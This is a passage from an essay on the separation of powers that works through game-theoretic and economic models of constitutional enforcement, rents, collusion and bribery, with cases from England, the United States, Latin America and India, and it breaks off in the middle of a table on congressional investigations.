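Levinson thinks rules about who decides can become more firmly established than rules about outcomes, partly because politicians cannot tell whom a rule about who decides will help in ten years. A party that loses a vote in the Senate today may want the Senate's protection after the next election. People who want to lock up suspected rebels, by contrast, know exactly how a ban on doing so will hinder them.

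Experience in Eastern Europe supports this, with a qualification. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, noted that countries leaving communism chose very different systems. Poland had highly proportional elections and a relatively strong president, while Hungary had a parliamentary government and something closer to majority voting. Countries seldom change such systems drastically, whichever they chose. But Hungary's rules lasted only while no single party could change them. After one party won two thirds of the parliamentary seats in 2010, it replaced the constitution and rewrote the election law without needing the opposition.

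Even a very powerful leader can have reason to accept limits. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to defeat his rivals. They will take risks for him only if they expect a reward, but once he has won, he is tempted to cheat them one at a time. If he lets them meet as a court that could bring him down, and that would abandon him if he cheated any of them, his promises become more credible and he can recruit more people. The court protects only its members, however.

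Self-interest may not be the only reason people obey a constitution. In a response to Levinson, Chafetz argues that people also feel morally obliged to be ruled by what their community has decided. This is hard to test, because an official who obeys out of conscience and one who fears the voters often do the same thing. They would act differently when breaking the rules was popular and safe, and Madison did not want to rely on conscience in that case.

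### A ruler and two groups

Theorists often treated a constitution as a contract. Calvert and Johnson point out that each party to a contract may gain by cheating. In business a court prevents this, but nobody outside the government can enforce a contract against it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asked instead when citizens would enforce the limits on government themselves. He treated this as a coordination problem, in which what each group should do depends on what it expects the other to do.

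In the game, a ruler governs two groups, A and B, and needs the support of at least one to stay in office. He can respect the rights of both or abuse one or both, for example by seizing property. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him or acquiesce. If both challenge him, the abuse fails and he loses office. If only one does, the abuse succeeds and he stays in office.

Some simple numbers show the problem. Say that the office is worth 2 to the ruler and that each group has 8 if he leaves it alone. A successful abuse takes 3 from a group and gives the ruler 1, with the rest going to waste. A challenge costs the group that makes it 1, whether or not it succeeds. If the ruler abuses B alone, the results are:

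| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A acquiesces | Ruler 3, A 8, B 5 | Ruler 3, A 8, B 4 |
| A challenges | Ruler 3, A 7, B 5 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

A does better by acquiescing, whatever B does, because it keeps 8 instead of 7. B can expect this, and challenging alone would reduce what it has left from 5 to 4, so B acquiesces too. The ruler ends up with 3, more than the 2 he would have had by behaving well.

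A ruler takes a bigger risk if he abuses both groups. Each group would have 5 if both acquiesced and 7 if both challenged him, while a group that challenged him alone would have 4. Either joint response can last, depending on what each group expects the other to do. A cautious ruler will therefore abuse one group and leave the other comfortable.

A has more reason to help if the game repeats every year. Suppose each group challenges the ruler whenever the ruler abuses the other, but if either group ever fails to, they stop cooperating and the ruler abuses both from then on. By refusing to help B, A saves 1 this year and loses 3 in every later year. If A gives next year's payoff a weight of *d*, the year after that *d*², and so on, its later losses add up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*). That exceeds 1 whenever *d* is more than a quarter, so helping is worthwhile even if A is fairly impatient.

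It is harder for A and B to agree on what counts as an abuse. Suppose the ruler puts a heavy tax on B's land and calls it a war measure. If B sees a violation and A sees an ordinary tax, A will not join B's challenge and it will fail. B may then conclude that A has broken their understanding, and refuse to help when the ruler abuses A. The ruler is deterred only if both groups would recognise the same act as a violation and each knows that the other would.

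A written constitution can help here, because it gives both groups the same list of violations in advance. Madison saw this use for a bill of rights, which he called "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community" in his letter to Jefferson. He thought the signal would work against officials who turned on the people, but not against a majority that wanted the abuse. In the game, if the ruler takes from B and shares the gains with A, A will not defend B, however clear the text is.

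Rival offices make violations easier to recognise. Citizens may not know whether a military programme exceeds the president's powers. But if Congress has refused to fund it and the president spends the money anyway, he has broken a rule that anyone can state in a sentence. Congress also has a strong reason to tell people about it. Hamilton, whom Chafetz quotes, similarly expected the state legislatures to "sound the alarm to the people". The rivals in Madison's design can thus give Weingast's groups the agreement they need about what counts as a violation, and the groups can punish an office that ignores another.

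### Three cases and an objection

Weingast applied his argument to seventeenth-century England. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the charters of towns that supported the opposition Whigs. The Tories, who were loyal to the crown, let him do it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well and dismissed many who would not support his policies. Leaders of both parties joined against him in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things the crown could not do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent. These events fit Weingast's game well, except that the parties also had help from a Dutch army led by William of Orange.

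The second case is from the United States in 1798, when the Federalists, who controlled Congress and the presidency, made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government and prosecuted newspaper editors who supported Jefferson. According to an account on Econlib, an economics website, Madison and Jefferson both thought the Constitution had failed. It survived partly because enough Federalist voters agreed that their own party was misusing its power and voted President John Adams out in 1800. But Jefferson won by only 73 electoral votes to 65, and taxes and a naval conflict with France were also on voters' minds, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement about the Constitution than the account suggests.

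Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American constitutional democracy had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The game would predict this exception. By the 1850s many Northerners thought Congress could lawfully keep slavery out of the western territories, while many Southerners thought such a law violated their rights. Because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a violation, they could not use the Constitution to decide when to unite.

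Calvert and Johnson object that the theory makes agreement look too easy, because it assumes that people who have settled on a constitution will recognize a violation of it. But people in politics argue about what has happened as well as about what to do. In Romania, for instance, liberals saw "Europe" as the source of the institutions the country needed, while nationalists saw it as a threat to the country's independence. Both groups could accept the same constitution and still disagree about whether a treaty with Europe breached it. Calvert and Johnson therefore describe a constitution as an evolving convention, in which each new dispute poses its own coordination problem and earlier solutions are never a perfect guide.

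### Dahl's objection and Carey's reply

Weingast's game has no separate branches of government, only a ruler and two social groups. Four decades earlier, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl argued that a society prevents tyranny by having many independent groups and widely shared habits of restraint, and that no constitution can prevent it without them. He pointed to Latin America, where several countries had adopted constitutions with separated powers and fallen under dictators anyway. Separated powers do not seem necessary either, since Britain is not a tyranny even though its cabinet normally leads a majority of the House of Commons.

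In his 1978 reply, *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model*, George Carey distinguished protection against fellow citizens from protection against rulers, and argued that the separation of powers was chiefly meant to prevent arbitrary and capricious government. A legislature that also executes the law can spare its friends or exempt its own members. Having many groups in society does not by itself prevent this, because most of the public will never hear of a particular favour.

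Dahl was right that separate branches are not enough. An office with no support outside the government can lose a fight even when the law is on its side. But his argument that separate branches are unnecessary is weaker. Britain has independent judges and an official opposition, so its citizens do not rely on social groups alone. Carey's reply is strongest on everyday abuses, because outsiders rarely see them, while a rival official may have the access and the motive to expose them.

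### Who can interfere at will

Philip Pettit's work on non-domination offers a way to judge the design by its effect on the people living under it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces those who interfere to respect the interests and ideas of the people affected. He wants law to govern public decisions, different parties to hold the powers of government, and the most important laws to be hard for majorities to change. He also wants citizens to be able to contest what the government does, which requires grounds for a complaint, a way to make it and a body that will hear it properly.

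By this standard, the design most helps people whom an official wants to harm. A president who wants to jail a critic needs a statute, a grand jury's indictment and a conviction by a trial jury, and the critic can contest the case in court. The president may still want to interfere but cannot do so at will.

The design does much less against domination by private people, which Pettit treats as a separate danger from domination by the state. In 1788 the Constitution left slavery in place, and enslaved people were subject to their owners' will with the support of the law. They could not vote, and hardly any official stood to lose by ignoring them, so the branches could check each other perfectly without ending this domination.

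### The fourth condition

Independence, means and motive are properties of each office. Common rules are a property of the whole arrangement, and they can also be put as a question:

- Common rules: do the rivals accept the same rules about who holds each office and which acts are valid, and is each of them unable to change those rules alone?

In 1842 Rhode Island had two rival governments and no agreed way to settle the dispute between them. Reformers who wanted more men to have the vote had drawn up a new constitution without the permission of the existing government, which still operated under a royal charter of 1663. Each side elected its own governor and legislature, and neither accepted the other's elections or laws as valid. Thomas Dorr, the reformers' governor, tried to seize the arsenal in Providence, and the charter government drove him out with its militia. The Supreme Court later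 declined to decide which government had been lawful.

Chafetz's point about unsettled boundaries means that rivals can go on arguing about how far their powers extend, provided they share rules for doing so, through votes, vetoes, lawsuits and elections. The rules need rivals just as much as the rivals need rules. In Hungary after 2010 everyone knew which rules were in force, but one party could rewrite them.

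A constitution's text can show whether one office may change the rules alone, but not whether powerful people will accept the rules when they lose. The best evidence for that comes from times when obeying the rules meant giving up something important. In March 1801 Adams gave up the presidency to Jefferson, whose supporters his government had prosecuted, and the army took its orders from the new president.

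## Formal models of two offices that check each other, and of bribery

Weingast's game has only one ruler, so it cannot show whether a second office would help. Economists who study that question treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, one that settles who will decide but not what they will decide. This leaves officials room to serve themselves. Economists use the term "rents" for the public resources that officeholders take for themselves, including stolen money, jobs for relatives, and projects that please an official but not the voters.

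In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1996, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1997), Persson, Roland and Tabellini asked when dividing power between an executive and a legislature lowers rents. They concluded that the two bodies need conflicting interests and that policy must require both to agree. A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows why.

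### What elections alone can do

Suppose a government can raise at most 100 a year in taxes, and public services cost 60. One ruler controls all the money. Voters cannot stop him from taking it, but they can see afterwards how much he took and vote him out.

If the ruler raises 100 and takes it all, he gets 100 once and loses office. Suppose voters will re-elect him as long as he takes no more than *r* a year. If *d* is the weight he gives to next year's money, as in Weingast's game, taking *r* every year is worth *r*/(1 − *d*) to him. He will stay within the limit only if that amount is at least 100, so *r* has to be at least 100(1 − *d*).

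With *d* at 0.8, *r* is 20. Voters pay 80 in tax and get 60 in services. They can't do better by being stricter, because if they allowed the ruler only 15 a year, good behaviour would be worth 75 to him, and he would take the 100 and leave.

A more patient ruler takes less. If *d* is 0.9, the rent falls to 10. A salary also lowers the rent, because he would lose it along with the office. If the office pays 10 a year and *d* is 0.8, voters can hold the rent to 12. But a ruler in his last permitted term has no future in office to protect, so *d* is effectively zero and he takes everything.

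### Two offices drawing on one budget

Suppose that two officials can each draw on the same revenue without the other's consent, and that voters judge each separately. If one takes *r*, the other can either take *r* too and stay in office or grab the remaining 100 − *r* and leave. Each will settle for *r* only if *r*/(1 − *d*) is at least 100 − *r*, so the lowest rent that stops either from grabbing the rest is 100(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). With *d* at 0.8, that is about 16.7 for each official and 33.3 for the two together, compared with 20 for the single ruler.

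The total rises because each official can threaten nearly the whole budget, so voters have to reward both of them for leaving it alone. Economists call this a common-pool problem. Fishing crews overfish a shared lake for a similar reason, since another crew may catch any fish they leave. In a discussion-paper version of their work, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), the three economists warned that a separation of powers can do harm if it creates such a problem.

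### Requiring both to agree

Persson and his co-authors also studied a division in which the president decides how much to tax and the legislature, treated for simplicity as one person, decides how to spend the money. The president gains nothing by raising more than voters want, because the legislature would control the extra money. If he values his salary at all, he will keep the budget down to win re-election. The legislature can then steal only what he has raised.

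Suppose the president raises 60 + *r*. The legislature can take *r* every year, or take 60 + *r* once and lose office. It will take only *r* each year if *r*/(1 − *d*) is at least 60 + *r*. The smallest rent that satisfies this is 60(1 − *d*)/*d*, or 15 when *d* is 0.8.

| Arrangement | Total rents | Tax that voters pay for 60 of services |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 | 80 |
| Two officials, each free to draw on the budget | 33.3 | 93.3 |
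| President sets the tax, legislature spends it | 15 | 75 |

Voters are worse off with a second office that can also take money, but better off with one that can only limit what the first takes. This is close to Montesquieu's distinction between the power of resolving and the power of rejecting.

Persson and colleagues add that the division can help voters learn what services really cost. Suppose they cost 60 in some years and 70 in others, and only officials know which kind of year it is. A single ruler would always claim 70 and keep the extra 10 in the years when services cost 60. The president in the last arrangement could not keep the extra money, so he has no reason to exaggerate, and voters can trust his figure more than the legislature's.

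Two offices can check each other only if they want different things. Grossman and Helpman (2006), in *Separation of Powers and the Budget Process*, modelled a legislature that writes a budget law before it knows which projects will be worthwhile, and an executive who spends the money after finding out. Everyone pays the same tax, but each branch cares only about the groups it represents. An executive who represents three groups out of ten counts only 30 per cent of the cost of each dollar, so she will fund a project for her own groups even if the last dollar brings them just 30 cents of benefit. A legislature that represents those three groups and three others counts 60 per cent of the cost. It wants to spend less on each of her groups than she does, so it sets a limit on total spending that sometimes binds her. If both branches represent exactly the same groups, the legislature still has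 the power to cap the budget but no reason to set a limit that would bind.

### What collusion does

The rent of 15 in the last arrangement depends on the president and the legislature acting separately. Suppose instead they agree that the president will raise the full 100, the legislature will take it, and the president will get a share. Behaving well is worth 75 to the legislature and only a salary to the president, so if the salary is small, both gain when the legislature keeps 80 and the president gets 20. To prevent the deal, voters would have to let the two take 20 a year between them, the same amount a single ruler would take. Perfect collusion therefore cancels the whole benefit of the second office. Voters still do better than under the common pool, because officials who cooperate don't compete to empty the budget.

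The deal requires trust, because once the president has raised the money, the legislature could keep all of it, and no court would make it pay him his share. Trust is easier between officials who expect to keep dealing with each other, such as members of the same party, and it might also be easier between the managers of two AI companies with the same owners. The discussion-paper version argues that collusion is a particular danger in parliamentary systems, where the legislature helps choose the government, and that the rules for appointing governments must be designed with it in mind.

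One office can also buy the other's agreement. Nakaguma (2020), in *Checks and Balances and Vote Buying in Legislatures*, a preliminary paper, modelled two groups of voters with one legislator each. One legislator, chosen at random, proposes how to divide the budget, and the other has to approve the proposal. The proposer can win approval by offering more to the other group's voters, as the check intended, or by offering rents to their legislator. In the second case, the need for approval increases corruption, since without it the proposer would not have to pay anyone. The proposer's own voters may support the bribe because it costs them less than a fair division would.

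Nakaguma finds vote buying more likely when voters are more polarized, when the existing division of resources is more unequal, and when legislators care less about staying in office. But Forteza and Pereyra use a different model in *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties* and find that separated powers are sure to benefit voters where politics is highly polarized and elections are not competitive. The effect of polarization evidently depends on a model's other assumptions.

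Nakaguma's example is the *mensalão* ("big monthly payment") scandal in Brazil. In June 2005 Roberto Jefferson, who led a small party, said that the treasurer of the governing Workers' Party had been offering members of Congress about 30,000 reais a month, then worth roughly 12,000 dollars, for their support. Investigators traced much of the money to fictitious advertising contracts with state companies. The leaders of the parties the scheme targeted had influence over about 175 members, more than a third of the lower house, though nobody established that all of them took money. President Lula denied knowing about the scheme and won re-election in 2006 with 60.8 per cent of the valid votes. His approval had fallen less among poorer voters than among richer ones and recovered more, which fits the idea that voters tolerate bribery when they like the policies it buys.

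### A test in India

Governments rarely add or remove an office in a way that isolates its effect. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies something close to an experiment in Indian local government. A Block Development Officer runs each administrative block and approves many of the permits a new business needs. State legislators cannot give the officer orders, but they can influence the officer's transfers and promotions. A commission draws legislators' constituencies without regard to the blocks, so some blocks fall under one legislator and others under several.

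The economists compared villages on either side of the borders between these two kinds of block. Villages under several legislators had 3 per cent more new firms and 7 per cent more light at night, a common measure of economic activity. When new constituency boundaries in 2008 brought a second legislator into a block, firm entry rose by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, and when a block went from several legislators to one, it fell by 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. The legislators' meetings with the officer probably matter, because each legislator can see what the others are asking for.

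These results count against the common-pool fear, at least in this setting, since more politicians did not mean more plunder. The benefit was also greater where the legislators belonged to different parties, as the argument about opposed interests predicts. But a block's party mix is not random, whereas its boundaries nearly are, and the economists call this part of their evidence suggestive. In constituencies with more shared blocks, election winners gained less wealth relative to the runners-up. The legislators do not have to agree before the officer acts, so the study is mainly about rivals who watch each other, not about vetoes.

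### How checks can make a president cheaper to bribe

Large majorities in several Latin American countries have voted to remove checks and balances, which is puzzling if checks lower politicians' rents. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation. A president who gets no rents has more to gain from a bribe, so a rich minority can buy his policies more cheaply.

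In the model, the population is a poor majority and a rich minority. The government taxes all incomes at the same rate, which cannot exceed a set maximum. The revenue pays for transfers to the poor, transfers to the rich, and rents for the president and a single legislator. The total cannot exceed the tax rate times average income. Poor and rich people care only about what they have left after taxes, transfers, and, for the rich, any bribes they pay.

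A politician cares about his own gains and about his group. His utility is

*α* · *v*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − *α*) · *U*,

where *R* is his rents, *b* his bribes and *U* the income of a typical member of the group he comes from. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how selfish he is. The function *v* rises more and more slowly, so the first bit of private gain means a great deal to him and later gains mean less.

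Events happen in this order:

1. Voters decide in a referendum whether the constitution will have checks and balances.
2. They elect a president and a legislator. The poor are the majority, and they elect politicians from their own group.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich can organise themselves to pay bribes. The chance that they can is *q*.
4. If they can, they offer bribes in return for particular policies.
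5. The president sets taxes, transfers and rents. If there are checks, the legislator may then divide the rents differently, but cannot change taxes or transfers.
6. The policies take effect and the rich pay any bribes they promised.

The legislator's power in the fifth step is enough to eliminate rents. The legislator would take any rents for himself, so the president leaves none in the budget and gives the money to the poor, whom he also cares about.

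### A worked case

Suppose average income is 1 and the highest possible tax rate is 0.5. Poor people are 80 per cent of the population and earn half of all income, so each earns 0.625, while each rich person earns 2.5. Politicians weigh their own gains and their group's welfare equally (*α* = 0.5), and *v* is the square root function.

Without checks, the president taxes at the maximum rate and raises 0.5. Each unit of revenue shared among the poor gives each of them 1.25, because they are 0.8 of the population. The president values rents *R* at √*R*, so he takes rents until their marginal value to him, 1/(2√*R*), falls to 1.25. This gives √*R* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.16, which leaves 0.34 for transfers, or 0.425 for each poor person. Each also keeps half of a pre-tax income of 0.625, and ends up with 0.7375.

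With checks and no bribery, the president takes nothing. The whole 0.5 goes to the poor, and each ends up with 0.9375.

If the rich can pay bribes, they have to compensate the president for what his own group loses. Since the two weights are equal, he will accept a loss of *L* for each poor person in return for a bribe of *L*², whose square root is *L*. The rich collect 0.8*L* altogether, so their net gain is largest when *L* is 0.4. They then pay a bribe of 0.16, and each poor person ends up with 0.5375. To keep his side of the bargain, the president could cut the tax rate to 0.3, give each poor person 0.1 and spend the rest on the rich.

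| | Each poor person | Each rich person | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.7375 | 1.25 | 0.16 in rents |
| Checks, no bribery | 0.9375 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Checks and bribery | 0.5375 | 2.05 | 0.16 in bribes |

The president receives 0.16 with or without checks, but the poor are 0.2 worse off when that 0.16 is a bribe. The rich pay the bribe to move 0.32 away from the poor.

The rich could not make such a deal with an unchecked president. He already takes rents up to the point where he values another 0.01 for himself exactly as much as 0.01 for the poor. If the rich paid him 0.01 to move 0.01 from the poor to them, neither he nor they would be better or worse off. Any larger shift would cost the rich at least as much as it brought them.

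At the referendum, the poor do not know whether bribery will be possible. Their expected payoff is 0.9375 − 0.4*q* with checks, and without checks it is 0.7375 for certain. They therefore prefer checks only if *q* is below one half.

The formulas in Acemoglu and colleagues give the same cut-off. They distinguish politicians who are selfish enough to sell all transfers to the poor from those who will only sell some of them. In this example the dividing line is an *α* of 5/9, so the president with an *α* of 0.5 falls on the less selfish side. (The square root does not quite meet their condition that extra rents become worthless as they approach total revenue. That condition guarantees that the president won't take everything, and here he takes 0.16 out of 0.5.)

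On the less selfish side of the line, the cut-off is one half whatever the maximum tax, because of the square root. On the other side, the cut-off depends on the maximum tax. If *α* is 0.6, the poor keep checks until *q* reaches 0.72 when the maximum tax is 0.5, but only until *q* reaches 0.6 when the maximum tax is also 0.6. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may apply to countries rich in oil or minerals, whose governments can raise a lot of revenue. Their prediction that inequality encourages the poor to remove checks is more fragile. Inequality makes no difference in the basic model, and the prediction holds only in variants, such as one that changes how politicians value rents and another in which the president sets the tax and the legislature decides how to spend it.

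The rich can also be worse off for having more influence. In the example, their expected income rises with *q*, from 1.25 when bribery is impossible to 1.65 when *q* is one half. If *q* goes any higher, the poor abolish the checks and the expected income of the rich falls back to 1.25.

### Courts and a second bribe

If honest courts can prevent bribery with probability *s*, the chance that it succeeds falls to (1 − *s*)*q*. With *q* at 0.8, the poor in the example would want to keep checks as long as the courts stopped more than 37.5 per cent of bribes.

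Corrupt courts can also help the poor. Acemoglu and colleagues consider judges who discover every bribe but will keep quiet for a bribe of their own. In the worked case, the rich then have to pay both a president and a judge to accept any given loss to the poor. Because this costs more, the rich pay each official 0.04 for a loss of 0.2 per poor person instead of 0.4, which leaves each poor person with 0.7375. The poor would have had the same amount without checks, so they never gain by removing the checks.

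The same calculation applies to any number of officials. If *n* of them must all consent and all can be bribed, each poor person loses 0.4/*n*. The result assumes that the judge comes from the poor and cares about them. A judge from the rich would favor the bargain and approve it without a bribe, so requiring another official's consent protects the public only if that official would object unless bribed.

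### Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their model to three countries where voters approved new constitutions that strengthened the president:

| Country and president | Referendum | Share in favour | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez | December 1999 | 72% | One legislative house instead of two; more legislative power for the president |
| Ecuador, Rafael Correa | September 2008 | 64% | President able to dissolve the legislature and to run again |
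| Bolivia, Evo Morales | January 2009 | 61% | President able to serve a second consecutive term; easier confirmation of officials |

In Venezuela the legislature gave Chávez the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, and for eighteen months in both 2007 and 2010. In 2004 it enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and allowed a simple majority to approve new ones. Five judges resigned in protest, and Chávez nominated seventeen new judges.

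Ecuador fits the model best. Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution, then cut spending, and protests drove him out within a year. Another president campaigned from the left, abandoned his programme, and lost office in 2005. Correa said that the old parties and the banks held the country captive. In April 2007, 82 per cent of voters backed his plan for a constitutional convention. His party won 80 of the convention's 130 seats. The convention began by dissolving Congress. Correa told Congress that his government was not for sale, and mocked opponents who went looking for "the man with the bag", meaning a bag of bribe money.

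Bolivia also had a record of broken promises. But Morales's party lacked two thirds of the seats in the constitutional assembly, and he had to give up plans for a single legislative house and unlimited re-election. The share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 per cent in 2005 to 50 per cent in 2009. Acemoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that people felt policy had moved closer to what they wanted, though a popular president could have produced the same rise even with the old checks in place.

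The cases show that many voters believed a rich elite controlled their politicians, and that presidents won support for stronger powers by promising to end that control. They do not establish that voters reasoned as the model assumes. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not identify the mechanism, and that none of the three presidents argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. A president may also break his promises because of a debt crisis or pressure from lenders, without taking a bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues chose the countries because voters there had removed checks, so a stronger test would also look at countries where the rich were just as influential and voters kept the checks.

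The model also leaves out what happens after the referendum. Its president serves one term, keeps caring about the poor, and never faces voters who want the checks back. Venezuelan voters approved a new constitution in 1999 and could not easily reverse what followed from it. In March 2017 the Supreme Court announced that it would take over the powers of the legislature, which the opposition had won at the last election, and it retreated only after protests. If the poor expected a president to lose interest in them once he was secure, they would give up their checks only if bribery were much more likely. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if politicians cared only about rents, the poor would never remove checks.

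### Gridlock as another explanation

Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, object that the bribery model does not explain why voters also helped presidents whose programme the rich supported. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori closed the legislature in 1992, and 71 per cent of poll respondents approved. Argentina's Carlos Menem weakened the courts while carrying out market reforms.

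They suggest that voters remove checks to end gridlock. In their model, an executive proposes a reform and the legislature blocks it. Voters can keep the checks and get no reform, or give the executive special powers and accept that he will take rents. Let *p* be the chance that the reform would do good, *a* the importance of getting the policy right and *r* the cost of the rents. If both branches would keep their positions whatever the facts, voters should grant special powers when *a*(2*p* − 1) is greater than *r*. With *a* at 1 and *r* at 0.3, they should do so if *p* is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6.

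The three economists tested this in a laboratory. In each of fourteen scenarios, participants chose between a rule with checks and one without. In most sessions the instructions did not mention politics and called the choices rule 1 and rule 2. Participants gave up the checks more often when there was gridlock, as predicted. But they also did so when the reform was more likely to do harm than good, and even when the legislature always told the truth, so that its refusal proved the reform was bad.

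The experiment asked participants in every scenario whether there was gridlock, which may have made them think about it more. Forteza and colleagues reply that real presidents emphasize gridlock much more strongly. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, the bribery model and the gridlock model both overestimate voters' judgment, because in both, voters give up checks only when they can expect to gain by it.

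## What political parties do to the rivalry, and what the record shows

Persson and his co-authors found that a second office stops protecting voters once its holder colludes with the first. Political parties, which the Constitution does not mention, make that kind of cooperation ordinary. A party runs candidates for the presidency and both houses of Congress, raises money for all of them and asks voters to judge them together.

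### Why a legislator's career depends on the party

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), Levinson and another law professor, Richard Pildes, argued that members of Congress rely on a party both to win elections and to enact policies they favour. Voters pleased with the president reward his party's candidates for Congress, and voters angry with him punish them. A senator who exposes a scandal in the administration therefore damages her own prospects if she belongs to the president's party and improves them if she belongs to the other.

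Competition between Congress and the president depends on whether the same party controls both. Under divided government, the president's opponents control at least one house, and they gain by investigating him and blocking his plans. The branches then behave much as Madison hoped. Under unified government, one party holds the presidency and both houses, and most of its members in Congress would lose by resisting the president. Levinson and Pildes concluded that the United States in effect has two systems of separated powers, one competitive and one cooperative.

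A House majority can issue the same subpoenas and withhold the same funding whichever party holds the presidency, but it has less motive to do so when the president is from its own party. The size of Congress weakens that motive further. A president who gives up a power loses something of his own, while a representative has only one vote in 435. She would gain little from any power she saved for Congress, but she would face her party's anger alone.

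Parties can also erode independence without any change to the constitutional text that protects it. The president cannot dismiss a senator, but if their party's voters admire the president, he can endorse a rival in the primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. That gives him some of the influence over who sits in the Senate that the Constitution denied him.

Parties have sometimes supported Madison's design. Lowi's *President v. Congress* (1997) recalls that in the early republic members of Congress nominated presidential candidates, and politicians expected the House to decide any election with three or more serious contenders. The presidency was becoming dependent on Congress. Around 1830, party conventions took over the nominations, and electors began pledging themselves to a party's candidate. By giving presidents a following outside Congress, parties made the presidency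 more independent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rise and Fall of Political Parties in America* defends parties more broadly, arguing that they strengthen the legislature and push officials to bargain.

How much Levinson and Pildes's argument matters depends on how often government is unified. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, an article about their work, notes that one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. Lowi counted divided government in 32 of the 52 years after 1946 and thought each party had settled permanently into its own branch, but that arrangement did not last. Every president who has taken office since 1993 began with majorities in both houses, and all of them before Trump's second term lost at least one house within two years.

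Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party in Congress subpoena power and similar tools during unified government. This would give the power to investigate to the party with a motive to use it. Germany's constitution already lets a quarter of the members of its parliament require a committee of inquiry. The risk is that opponents will use inquiries to harass a president who has done nothing wrong, although a subpoena alone cannot stop him from governing.

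### Quarrels inside a party and loyalty to an office

Cass Sunstein, another law professor, praised the article but thought it might overstate its case in places. His example, NYU Law reports, was Arlen Specter, a Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee under a Republican president and tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers.

Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, makes a fuller objection, arguing that scholars have studied the fights between the parties and overlooked the fights within them. They treat partisanship as a fixed identity, whereas he sees it as the product of rules that make it easier or harder for members to act together. Leaders in both houses decide which bills reach the floor, and they use that power to keep divisive ones off it. Donors reward loyalty, but members who can raise their own money are freer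 to disobey.

Divisions within a majority party can restrain a president of the same party or protect a president of the other party. Elinson gave an example of each in an earlier essay for the law blog Balkinization (2020). In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses but failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. Conservative Republicans wanted outright repeal, while moderates wanted a replacement that kept their constituents insured. In 2019, under divided government, disagreements among Democrats delayed the House's impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump for months and narrowed the charges.

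The essay appeared just after Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died, when several Republican senators were uneasy about a quick vote on her successor. Elinson doubted that their leader could be sure of a majority. A month later the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett by 52 to 48, with only one Republican voting against her. Elinson had allowed for this, writing that judicial appointments may be unusually good at bridging a party's differences.

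Quarrels inside a party restrain some presidential acts much more than others. The health care bill needed a majority in each house, so a few defectors defeated it. When a president acts under powers he already claims, a few defectors from his party are seldom enough for Congress to pass a law stopping him over his veto. Elinson's argument is therefore strongest on legislation and weakest on the unilateral acts that most worry critics of presidential power.

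Another reply is that an office still shapes the person who holds it. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* says it is not odd for President Biden to see things differently than he did as a senator, because the two offices carry different duties. But the essay concedes that the design works less clearly in Congress. Many members defend their party by staying silent when its president does something they would call unconstitutional if the other party's president did it.

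### Investigations by Congress

Investigations are a good test of Congress's motives because either house can start one without the consent of the other or the president. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compiled a list of every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, covering nearly 12,000 days of hearings. They report in Good Authority, a political science website, that Congress was consistently more willing to investigate when the other party held the White House.

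The gap was wide when the parties were strongly polarised, before 1937 and again since the 1980s. Between those periods, conservative Southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, and committees regularly investigated presidents of their own party. J. William Fulbright, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, challenged Lyndon Johnson's administration over Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. These cases count against the claim in New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* that the separation of powers has long had no practical effect under unified government. The essay cites Watergate, the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence agencies and the Iran-Contra hearings, which all took place under divided government, but it leaves out Fulbright.

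Other data show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) summarises David Parker and Matthew Dull's study of congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004. Under divided government, investigations were longer and more frequent in the House, but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

None of these studies shows that the wish for re-election causes the pattern. Lowande and Peck (2015), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, looked for a change that altered the electoral motive and little else, and used the Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced popular election of senators in 1913. Voters had always elected the House, so it served as a comparison. If electoral motives drive investigations, divided government should have affected House investigations all along and Senate investigations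 only after 1913.

They collected 353 investigations of alleged misconduct or mismanagement between 1789 and 1927. For each department and year, they estimated how much divided government raised the chance that a chamber would open an investigation, allowing for federal spending, the spread of merit-based hiring and the time since the last investigation. The increases, in percentage points, were:

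| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
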